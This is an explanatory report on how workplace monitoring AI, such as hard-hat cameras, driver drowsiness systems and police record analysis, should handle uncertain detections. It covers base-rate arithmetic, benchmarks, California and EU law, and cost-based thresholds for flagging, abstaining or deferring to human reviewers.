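# How workplace monitoring AI should handle uncertain detections

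## What workplace monitoring systems detect and why some cases are unclear

Workplace monitoring AI is software that uses camera footage, sensor readings or written records to estimate whether someone at work is breaking a rule or is in danger. Employers use it to look for missing hard hats, people too close to machinery, drowsy drivers, and misconduct in messages or timesheets. Many of the cases it picks up are clear, but in others the worker's head may be out of the picture, or an odd shift pattern that looks like fraud may be due to illness. Whoever installs the system has to decide beforehand how it should handle unclear cases, and to decide sensibly they need to know what makes those cases unclear.

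### Three kinds of system

Fixed cameras on building sites, in warehouses and in mines usually feed a detector, a model trained to find particular things such as people, helmets and vests. Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, so a safety manager can write a rule as a sentence. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) covers the use of one of these, the system of the same name, in mining. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) shows how such a model handles a rule. Its dataset pairs pictures of traffic, construction and warehouses with written safety rules and labels each rule as complied with, violated or not applicable.

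In vehicle cabs, the camera faces the driver. Motive, which sells safety technology to vehicle fleets, makes a dashcam that runs a model on the device and immediately sounds an alert in the cab. According to Work Truck, Motive then checks every event with further AI and some human review, and managers see only the events that pass these checks. Some cab systems need no camera. The drowsiness warning that EU law requires in most new cars, vans and lorries relies mainly on steering and lane position. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), one sign of a sleepy driver is making fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones.

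Other software analyses messages, calls, logins or rosters rather than observing the workplace directly. London's Metropolitan Police is running a pilot with the data company Palantir that joins records the force already held in separate systems. A spokesperson quoted in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* said evidence suggested a correlation between failings in standards and high levels of sickness, absence or overtime. In its own statement, the force described a more specific pattern, in which an officer is rarely at work and has declared a second job. After a week of targeted work with these tools, the force was assessing 98 officers for abuse of the rostering system and had sent prevention notices to about 500 more. Jaffer reported in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (2026) that the pilot was still running on 2 December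 2026. Employers can also monitor speech. Burger King announced a headset chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

### One detection, from sensor to consequence

On a hypothetical building site, everyone must wear a hard hat. At 10:42 a camera records a few seconds of video as a worker crosses the loading bay. The software finds the person in one frame, isolates the head, and gives the case a score of 0.83 for a possible violation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The installer has set the threshold, the score at which the system changes what it does, at 0.60. Below that, the system would pass the case, which means treating it as no violation and reporting nothing. At 0.83, it flags the case, which means reporting a violation as its own finding.

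The flag triggers an alert, a message about the case sent to the supervisor's phone. The supervisor walks over, and the worker puts on a hat or explains why they aren't wearing one. The result may be a friendly word, an entry in the safety log or, after several entries, a disciplinary meeting.

Real systems arrange these steps differently. Motive alerts the driver before anyone has checked the detection, and the manager hears later. The process went much further in a Metropolitan Police case. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that investigators, using Palantir's software and monitoring of work devices, found that the head of the force's volunteer officers had used a police phone to copy intimate images of a woman. A misconduct hearing and dismissal followed. The law partly determines how many of these steps can follow a flag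 without a human decision.

The score is the weak point in the chain. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of a violation only if the model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are real violations. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Detections of two workers may both score 0.5, one because the sun was in the lens and the other because the helmet was a type absent from the training data, and these cases need different handling.

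### Four sources of doubt

The simplest reason a case is unclear is poor evidence, as when glare, distance, darkness or a stack of pallets hides what the rule covers. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on industrial safety, labels a piece of protective equipment as missing only if the relevant part of the body is visible and the equipment is clearly absent. Otherwise the label is "unknown". A detector without an "unknown" label is liable to report a missing helmet when the worker's head is just hidden from view.

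Unclear evidence often becomes clearer with more footage, because people move and the lighting changes. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) allow extra time for this in cameras that detect distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who has looked down into the cab for 3.5 seconds, but it may take up to 1.5 seconds longer if something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings degrades the reading. If the system cannot see enough of the face to work properly, waiting no longer helps, and the manufacturer must inform the driver of the limitation, on a display or in written information.

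A detection can also be uncertain because the scene is unlike anything in the model's training data, even if the picture is sharp. The scene might include a new machine, an unusual uniform, or a task that happens twice a year. *General Hazard Detection* reports that current models struggle with unseen scenarios and with scenes where several rules interact. More video of the same scene adds little, but a person who knows the site can judge the case now, and engineers can later add labelled examples so that the model can handle similar cases.

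Unfamiliar scenes are also dangerous because the confidence score may not drop. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) warns that vision-language models can hallucinate, producing plausible output that the image doesn't support. It also cites findings that asking a model to reason step by step can make it systematically overconfident. The probabilities then reflect how well the answer fits the model's own reasoning rather than how clear the image was.

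Some cases are unclear because the rule is vague, even when the scene is clear. For example, nobody can say exactly when a tired driver becomes a violation. The European Commission's drowsiness regulation uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. The vehicle must give a warning at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may give one at level 7 ("sleepy, no effort to keep awake"). In the validation tests, a warning at level 7 counts as correct, and a missing warning at level 7 does not count as an error. Many site rules don't define a grey area this explicitly. If a rule doesn't specify whether a hard hat pushed back on the head counts as worn, a camera can't settle the question. Someone with authority over the rule has to decide, preferably once for all such cases.

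The last source of uncertainty is missing context, when the system's data lacks the facts that would explain or excuse what it detected. The pharmacist Lannie Duong had an employer who tracked the length of her appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long. She told the Associated Press that she often worked through interpreters (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows*, 2026). Without that fact, even accurate timings could mislead. The police records have the same weakness, since illness can also cause frequent sick leave, and the force itself describes the patterns as possible signs of welfare concerns as well as misconduct.

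More footage provides the missing context in some cases but not others, as two examples from Zhu and colleagues show. If a worker in full protective equipment is standing behind a reversing forklift, a few more seconds of video will show the forklift move. But a technician beside a stopped machine is safe only if someone has isolated its energy source, which may have happened out of view. Footage also won't show an authorised exception, such as a permit to work inside a barrier, because it is recorded on paper or remembered by a foreman. Linking the system to permit records can settle some of these cases if someone entered the permit, but the rest need a person to review them.

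### Five things the system can do

When the system passes or flags a case, it commits to an answer. If it doesn't commit, it can abstain, logging the case as undecided, or defer, sending the case to a human reviewer who decides. A worker in the loading bay can't tell abstaining from passing, because nothing happens in either case. But the log marks abstentions as undecided, so an auditor can later find them and ask why there were so many near one camera.

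Before doing any of these four things, the system can wait for more frames. Waiting helps when a worker's head is hidden, because it may come into view within seconds. It doesn't help when a rule is ambiguous, and it may take too long when someone is behind a reversing forklift. A single case can also involve more than one kind of doubt. If glare obscures a technician inside a barrier, waiting may show clearly who the technician is and what they are wearing, but not whether they have a permit.

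In selective prediction, a model decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough, and its coverage is the share of cases it decides. If the invented site's system deferred 300 of every 10,000 checks, its coverage would be 97%.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

The invented site's cameras make 10,000 checks in one 8-hour shift, each judging one person once against the hard-hat rule. Fifty of these checks are real violations, so the base rate, the share of checks that are real violations, is 0.5%. The detector catches 90% of the real violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950 checks. For now, it can only pass or flag each check.

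| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No violation | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The 5 real violations that the system passed are misses. The 199 wrong flags are false alarms, which are flags or alerts for cases that were not violations. Recall, the share of real violations that the system flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, is 45 out of 244, or 18%. The supervisor gets a flag about every two minutes, and more than four in five are wrong. These conditions can lead to alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or less often because they have received too many alerts or too many false ones.

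Nothing has malfunctioned here. Harmless checks outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps the rest. With recall $r$, base rate $b$ and a share $f$ of harmless cases wrongly flagged,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A detector that caught every violation would raise precision only to 20%, while halving the wrong flags would raise it to 31%. A "false positive" percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Sean Ritchie of the technology vendor Solera argued in Transport Topics that cab video systems need human intelligence as much as AI, and put the false positive range for even the best AI-only products at 2% to 10%. If 10% of flags are wrong, a manager can trust nine in ten of them. If 10% of harmless cases are wrongly flagged, the invented site gets 995 false alarms a shift and a precision of about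 4%.

Recall of 90% is a generous assumption for some tasks. Under the EU regulation, a drowsiness warning can be approved with an average sensitivity (recall) of just over 40%. The Commission chose that threshold because the systems measure sleepiness indirectly, people differ, and the technology was still immature. For record monitoring, there are often no accuracy figures. The Metropolitan Police statement gives the number of officers under assessment or investigation, but not the number of people the software flagged who turned out to have done nothing wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate the software's precision.

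### What current models can judge

Two 2026 benchmarks give a fair idea of how well vision-language models interpret workplace scenes. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) turned 362 written laboratory scenarios into 1,207 computer-generated pictures, since staging real chemical spills is unsafe. Seven models had to decide whether each scene contained a hazard. In one condition they saw only the picture, and in another they got only a written list of the objects, their states and their relationships.

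Both models did better with the written list than with pictures. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 from pictures and 0.94 from the list, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 and 0.96. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models have the safety knowledge but have trouble working out from pictures how objects relate to each other. That seems right, though Gemini's picture score is probably too high, because the same model judged which pictures were good enough to include and rejected some valid ones whose hazards were hard to see.

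Those scores overstate how well the models would work on real sites. Chakraborty and colleagues had only 21 real photographs, 13 of them with hazards. Three small models found one hazard each before special training, and the best of them found seven afterwards. The researchers had also dropped ten scenarios because no single image could show the hazard, so the test leaves out many of the missing-context cases. Hazards also appeared in 37% of the generated pictures, far more often than on the invented site. That site's detector, which has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of hazard-free cases, would have a precision of 96% on the generated pictures, compared with 18% on the site.

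SafeSceneReason requires more reasoning, with 1,000 test questions on compliance, causes, comparisons and remedies. Zhu and colleagues ran eight models on them in mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 88.7% correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered 70.7%. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 37.4% to 89.0% after training on safety questions with worked reasoning, so a firm doesn't need to buy the largest model to get a good score. Kimi K2.6 got 78% of the compliance questions right but only 54% of those on identifying hazards, a task closer to a camera system's routine work.

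None of this measures whether a model declines to answer when the picture is too poor. The test has a fixed set of options, one of them correct, and Zhu and colleagues count an ambiguous reply as wrong. A model that declined to answer would therefore be marked wrong, while one that guessed would have some chance of being right.

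## Decide what a detection may lead to

A wrong flag may distract a worker for a second or lead to the worker losing their job, depending on what the employer does with it. A benchmark doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every wrong answer the same. The employer therefore has to decide what each detection may lead to before deciding how much uncertainty to accept.

### Five consequences, from a warning to dismissal

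The least serious consequence is a warning that only the worker notices, such as a light at the loading bay or a voice in the cab. If it is a false alarm, the worker looks up, finds nothing wrong and carries on. Stopping a machine is more serious because a false alarm then interrupts the work, may reduce the pay of anyone on piece rates, and can be dangerous if a crane halts with its load swinging.

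A coaching talk, where a supervisor discusses safe working without punishing anyone, makes the worker answer for something that may not have happened. An entry in the worker's personnel file can affect them for longer, because a manager who never saw the video may read it a year later when choosing whom to lay off. Discipline and dismissal take away pay, rank or the job.

The more a false alarm would harm a worker, the more certain an employer should be before acting on a detection. Even if the invented site's scores were perfectly calibrated, 17 of every 100 flags scored 0.83 would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only sounds a beep, but not if it leads to dismissal. The site's actual error rate is much higher, since 199 of its 244 flags per shift are false alarms. If 200 people work the shift and every flag goes on file, each person collects about one false entry per shift.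 If three entries triggered a disciplinary meeting, most workers who had never taken their hats off would be called to one within a week or so.

Repeated flags also prove less than they seem to. A worker whose helmet is of a type absent from the training data may get a flag every day, and the growing count reflects the same mistake each time. Nor does a higher score help when the system lacks a fact. For the heavier consequences an employer needs evidence of another kind, and the invented site sets its requirements accordingly:

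| Consequence | What a false alarm costs the worker | What the invented site requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light or sound | A moment's distraction | A flag |
| Machine stop | Interrupted work, sometimes pay | A flag from a camera tested at that machine |
| Coaching talk | An undeserved correction | A person has watched the clip and agrees |
| Entry on the personal file | A mark that later managers may rely on | A reviewer has also checked permits and asked the worker |
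| Discipline or dismissal | Pay or the job | Evidence from outside the system, a hearing and a manager's decision |

### What a strict standard lets through

Strict limits on acting on detections can make workers less safe. If a supervisor can't speak to a worker until someone has watched the clip, the worker may spend the rest of the shift under a crane without a hard hat. If nothing goes on file without a conversation, a dangerous habit can go unnoticed for months and may injure a colleague. Business groups made a related complaint about California's new laws. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described one bill as severely restraining workplace safety tools and the other as regulating low-risk uses.

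Employers can avoid much of this conflict by separating protection from blame. Warnings and machine stops have to happen within seconds, and they do the least harm to a wrongly flagged worker. Discipline does the most harm and can wait several days for evidence. The EU's drowsiness regulation, which makes a warning at level 7 optional, follows the same logic. The standard for warnings can't be too low, though, because too many warnings cause alert fatigue.

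An employer can also make a place safer without accusing anyone. If thirty unclear hard-hat cases come from the loading bay in a week, the site can put a rack of helmets at the entrance and send someone to watch, without identifying the workers in the images. If someone may be standing behind a reversing forklift, a supervisor should get them out at once, even on weak evidence, because moving a worker out of danger on full pay isn't a punishment.

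The objection still has some force when a worker ignores warnings and doesn't show up clearly on camera. A manager then has to go and look, and the danger continues in the meantime. The strict standard seems worth the delay for dismissal, and probably for file entries. This is less clear for coaching talks, and a site with severe hazards could reasonably let a supervisor start the conversation before anyone has checked the clip, provided the supervisor opens with a question.

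### Workers who lost pay or work

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), describes a company that put AI cameras in its vans to judge how safely its delivery drivers drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and as a result they wrongly missed a bonus. The account doesn't give the number of drivers or the sums. The system made this error because it lacked context, and the drivers lost income only because their pay depended on the penalties.

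Uber Eats asked Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in England, for selfies and compared them with his stored photograph. In 2021 he lost his account, and with it his access to work on the app, after the company told him of continued mismatches. Manjang, who is Black, brought a discrimination claim with funding from the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union, and Uber paid to settle it in 2024. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access, and no tribunal ruled on this because the case settled.

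Both cases are several years old. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, mentions people mistakenly fired because of automated systems but names none of them. This is not enough evidence to estimate how often such firings happen. Workers may not know that a score was behind a decision, which is one reason recent laws require notices.

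### California: a person must corroborate

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers any automated decision system, meaning software derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose simplified output helps people make decisions that materially affect someone. A hard-hat camera that gives a score of 0.83 would be covered once a manager used that score to discipline a worker.

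The law bars employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies on it primarily must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for discipline or dismissal. A detection therefore can't count towards punishment if a reviewer watches the clip and still can't tell whether the detection is correct.

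The act doesn't define "primarily". Once someone has shown that a system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer would be wise to treat any discipline that began with a flag as falling under the corroboration rule.

Corroboration can be weak, though. The June draft that the Assembly committee analysed required an independent investigation. The final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output, so watching the clip again may be enough, even though it won't supply missing context such as a permit. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that a manager would do more, reviewing evaluations, personnel files, work product and peer reviews, and interviewing witnesses. The act offers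 these only as examples, but an employer who wants to avoid wrongful discipline should follow the firm's reading. On the invented site, checking the permit log and talking to the worker would settle most of the hard cases.

An employer who relied primarily on a system must also give the worker a separate written notice in plain language, at the same time as the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, name a contact, explain the worker's right to a description of their data, and state that the employer may not retaliate. The June draft would have given workers a copy of twelve months of data. The final act gives them a "meaningful, objective description", which may not be enough to show that a camera misread a particular moment.

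The protection has gaps. The June draft covered independent contractors and app deactivations, but the final act covers only employees. Its corroboration rule applies only to disciplinary and termination decisions, and the act doesn't define discipline, so the van drivers' lost bonus might fall outside the rule. A union contract can waive the law if the waiver is explicit and the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management. The penalty is $500 per violation. Workers can't sue under the act themselves, but the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it and can also seek damages and court orders.

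Newsom signed a second law on the same day. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), it bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect data from measurements of the nervous system. The act sets no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives 1 January of the following year as the usual default, which would be 1 January 2027.

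The act doesn't define "emotional state", but still lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". It is unclear whether this permits emotion inference for safety purposes or only confirms that other safety tools remain legal. A camera that detects drooping eyelids is probably lawful on either reading, because sleepiness is closer to a bodily condition than to a feeling, but a dashboard that labels drivers as angry or stressed is much riskier.

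### The European Union: duties that arrive at different times

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or for decisions on promotion or termination. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system used in employment qualifies. Whether one does probably depends partly on what the employer does with its detections. A camera that sounds a buzzer at a saw and identifies nobody arguably falls outside the category, while one that adds its detections to personnel files clearly falls inside it.

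A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date also given in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Under the 2024 text, suppliers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and inform workers and their representatives before using a system. A worker seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, and the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) is a manual for businesses on this right. A person with the power to overrule a system may never use it, and Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) finds that the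 rules neglect the quality of oversight.

The delay doesn't affect the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and the Act's preamble doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the rules on drowsiness cameras are clearer for EU employers than for Californian ones.

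Another rule already in force is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the rule. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a credit agency produced a score and a bank employee made the final decision to refuse a loan. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned credit, but a firm whose managers nearly always follow a vendor's misconduct score should expect to face the same argument.

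People who work through apps have the most detailed protection, at least on paper. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or to do anything equally damaging. Overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and, on request, review the decision and reply within two weeks.

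If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadline for correction runs from the date of the decision, so a worker who asks for a review after ten days may get the answer after that deadline has passed. Authorities can fine platforms that break these rules up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

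These rules generally reach private companies only through national law, and the deadline for that was 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 member states to meet it, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans, and some, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, already met parts of the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had published no draft by late September. If an app closes a Berlin courier's account now, the courier can invoke the GDPR but probably not the directive's two-week review.

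### Records of undecided cases

None of these laws has separate rules for cases that a system or a reviewer left undecided. Auditors need those records, but they put the people in them at risk, because a manager who sees "undecided" seven times beside one name will tend to suspect that person. The same Assembly committee's analysis of the surveillance bill, *AB 1883* (2026), warns that employers can build vast dossiers on their staff. The invented site needs rules on how long it keeps undecided records, who sees them and how workers can challenge them.

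The site deletes the footage and the worker's identity after 30 days, and for a year keeps only the camera, time, score, reason for doubt and outcome. The GDPR lets firms keep personal data only as long as they need it, and the 30-day limit is a choice about how to apply that rule. The AI Act will require employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which the site can do without keeping video. If there is an accident or a worker disputes a case, the site keeps the footage until the matter closes, because deleting it could destroy the worker's evidence. If nobody resolves a deferred case within ten working days, it closes with no finding, so that no one remains under suspicion indefinitely.

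Reviewers and auditors can open the records, workers can see their own, and line managers and promotion panels have no access. The GDPR gives people in the EU a general right of access to their personal data, whereas SB 947 gives a right to a description only after an employer has relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Under SB 947 alone, a Californian worker might never learn that a camera had logged forty undecided detections of them.

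Any worker on the invented site can add a missing fact, such as a permit number, and ask a second reviewer to check the case. The site replies within two weeks, a limit borrowed from the directive. If the worker is right, the site corrects every copy of the record, including the supervisor's tally and any label that engineers have saved for training. The site may not hold a complaint against the worker, and SB 947 and the directive also forbid retaliation.

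The site also bars anyone from counting undecided cases against a worker, however many there are. The case for counting them rests on arithmetic. If each of seven undecided cases had a 20% chance of being a real violation, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one real violation would be

$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 0.79$$

But the cases are rarely independent. If the camera flagged all seven because it doesn't recognise one worker's helmet, they are all correct or all wrong, and the probability that at least one is correct stays near 20%. Even at 79%, nobody could tell the worker which incident to answer for, so the worker could not offer a defence.

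SB 947 keeps uncorroborated output out of discipline and dismissal. The site's ban also covers promotions, shift allocation and rankings on a manager's dashboard, which SB 947 does not mention. If undecided cases cluster in one area, managers may still send someone to observe it, but they must base any action affecting a worker on what the observer saw.

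## Weigh the costs of flagging, abstaining and deferring

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the detection leads to. To choose between passing, flagging, abstaining and deferring, an employer also needs figures for the harm of a miss, the cost of a review and the probability that the case is a real violation. The employer can then use fairly simple arithmetic to find the action with the lowest expected cost.

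### Chow's rule

The arithmetic for weighing these costs comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character, which researchers call a reject option, and in 1970 he worked out how refusals trade off against errors. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives Chow's result that the machine should refuse whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a refusal. Chow's rule remains the standard starting point, for instance in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

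The simplest version treats missed violations and false alarms as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error. The machine then answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to yes. A workplace needs a version that treats missed violations as worse, since they can lead to injuries and most false alarms can't.

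### From three costs to two thresholds

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is a real violation. At the invented site, a miss costs 90, a false alarm 10 and a review 3, in arbitrary units, and correct answers cost nothing. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, and that multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision. The decisions therefore depend on the ratios between costs, such as a miss being nine times as bad as a false alarm.

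| Action | Cost if the violation is real | Cost if there is none | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 0 | $90p$ |
| Flag | 0 | 10 | $10(1-p)$ |
| Defer to a perfect reviewer | 3 | 3 | $3$ |
| Defer to a reviewer who makes mistakes | 12 | 3.5 | $3.5 + 8.5p$ |
| Abstain, with no follow-up | 90 | 0 | $90p$ |

The expected cost is the average over many cases with the same $p$. If the site has no reviewer, flagging is cheaper than passing when

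$$10(1-p) < 90p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.10$$

The system should therefore flag many cases that are probably harmless. Flagging 100 cases at $p = 0.15$ produces 85 false alarms and costs 850, while passing them all produces 15 misses and costs 1,350. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Any threshold implies how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, even if nobody chose that ratio. The installer's original threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss, which is an odd assumption for a missing hard hat warning.

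If the reviewer is perfect, a review costs 3 whether or not the detection is correct. Passing costs less than 3 when $p$ is below 3/90, or about 0.033, and flagging costs less than 3 when $p$ is above 0.70. The system should defer when $p$ is between those thresholds.

This middle band exists only if a review costs less than 9, which is the expected cost of both passing and flagging at $p = 0.10$. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers* (Hu, 2011) gives the general condition that a review must cost less than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, here 900/100. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* makes the same point about tests in general, whose cost can't be judged sensibly without knowing what the errors cost.

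Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of real violations and upholds 5% of false ones. Deferring a real violation then costs 3 for the review plus a tenth of 90, which makes 12. Deferring a harmless case costs 3 plus a twentieth of 10, which makes 3.5. Setting the expected cost of deferral equal to the cost of passing, and then to the cost of flagging, gives

$$90p = 3.5 + 8.5p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.043, \qquad 10(1-p) = 3.5 + 8.5p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.35$$

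The band shrinks from 0.033–0.70 to 0.043–0.35, with nearly all the loss at the top. Above 0.35, the reviewer wrongly clears too many real violations to be worth consulting. Even free reviews would raise the upper threshold only to 0.51. Above that, a case the reviewer cleared would still have more than a 10% chance of being a real violation, so the site should flag it anyway.

Doctors reason the same way about imperfect tests. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe two thresholds for the probability of disease, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one, because the test result could not justify a different decision in either case.

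On the invented site, sending the detector's current flags to a reviewer would cost less than flagging them directly. The detector's 45 correct flags, 199 false alarms and 5 misses cost 2,440 per shift. Sending the same 244 cases to the imperfect reviewer would cost about 1,690, including 732 for the reviews. The saving depends on the reviewer being able to handle 244 cases and reach the loading bay in time to be useful.

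### When a flag goes on a personal file

If a flag leads to an entry on the worker's personal file, the site sets the cost of a false alarm at 200. A perfect reviewer should then see every case with a probability between 0.033 and 0.985. Assuming for now that the 10:42 case's score of 0.83 is its true probability, the system should issue a warning at once, because the score is well above both upper thresholds for warnings. It should also send the case to the reviewer as a possible file entry. The system can do both because the two consequences are separate.

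With an imperfect reviewer and a false alarm cost of 200, the deferral band runs from 0.143 to 0.94. Its lower threshold is more than four times as high as with a perfect reviewer. A reviewer who upholds 5% of false accusations exposes every innocent worker in the queue to an average cost of 10. In weak cases, that risk outweighs the chance of catching a real violation, so sending every doubtful case to a person isn't necessarily the kind option.

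### When the probability itself is uncertain

All of this assumes that $p$ is right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated.

One response is to act only when the uncertainty in $p$ can't change the decision. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, tried this on American kidney donations. Organ banks offer each kidney to patients in waiting-list order, but sometimes depart from the order when they fear nobody will accept the kidney in time. Departing from it needlessly is unfair to patients near the top, but keeping to it may waste the kidney. Pollack and colleagues treated the unfairness as half as bad as the waste, so they favored keeping to the order when the chance of early acceptance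 was at least two thirds. Their models recommended an action only if the whole 99% confidence interval for that chance was on one side of two thirds.

The models decided 93.5% of the 21,574 kidney test cases and deferred the other 6.5%. The deferral rate was probably this low largely because the training data covered roughly 100,000 kidneys, and few worksites will have as many labelled violations. A stronger model decided the deferred cases, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better.

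At the invented site without a reviewer, the method would treat two cases with the same estimate differently. If 4 of 20 similar past cases were real, the estimate is 0.20, with a 99% interval of about 0.06 to 0.49. That interval includes the flagging threshold of 0.10, so the system abstains. If 80 of 400 were real, the interval is about 0.15 to 0.26, which is above the threshold, so the system flags. Expected cost alone doesn't justify the difference, because it depends only on the best estimate, which is 0.20 in both cases. The reason to abstain in the first case is either caution or a suspicion that an estimate from 20 cases is wrong as well as imprecise.

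That suspicion is strongest for unfamiliar scenes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, where the classes overlap or the model can't capture the pattern, from novelty rejection, where a case is too unlike the training data. The cost table deals with ambiguity, but for a new machine or an unusual uniform, the system has no trustworthy $p$ to put in it. The paper describes a separate filter that checks how familiar a case is before the model judges it. A site could send the cases this filter stops straight to a person.

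### When abstaining is right

If nobody follows up the log entry, abstaining has the same expected cost as passing, $90p$, because any violation continues either way. If the invented site's system abstained on all 244 cases it now flags, and nobody opened the log, the shift would contain 50 misses and cost 4,500, the same as with the cameras off. An undecided record can also cast suspicion on a worker, so abstaining may cost more than passing. Elkan's term for this is dominance, where one option never costs less than another, whatever the truth, and so is not worth choosing.

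Abstaining is worthwhile only when a further step follows. Most often, the system abstains for a second or two while it collects more frames, then decides.

The system also shouldn't send cases for individual review when the rule itself is unclear. Until the site decides whether a pushed-back hat breaks the rule, there is no correct answer for $p$ to describe, and reviewing forty such cases a month would cost 120 without resolving the question. The system should log them together until the site rules. If the worker is standing under a crane, it should also sound a warning, which is justified however the site later interprets the rule.

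The site may also keep cases so that someone can check a sample later. Suppose workers' heads are often hidden from one camera, and the system gives each case a 0.02 probability of being a violation. That is below the lower threshold, so the system should do nothing at the time. If it logs 300 of these cases in a month as undecided, a reviewer can check 15 of them at a cost of 45. If the true rate is 2%, such a sample would contain three or more violations only about 3 times in 1,000. Finding three would therefore be strong evidence that the 0.02 is wrong and that the site should move the camera. If the system had passed the cases instead of logging them as undecided, nobody would know which ones to sample.

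### Waiting for more evidence
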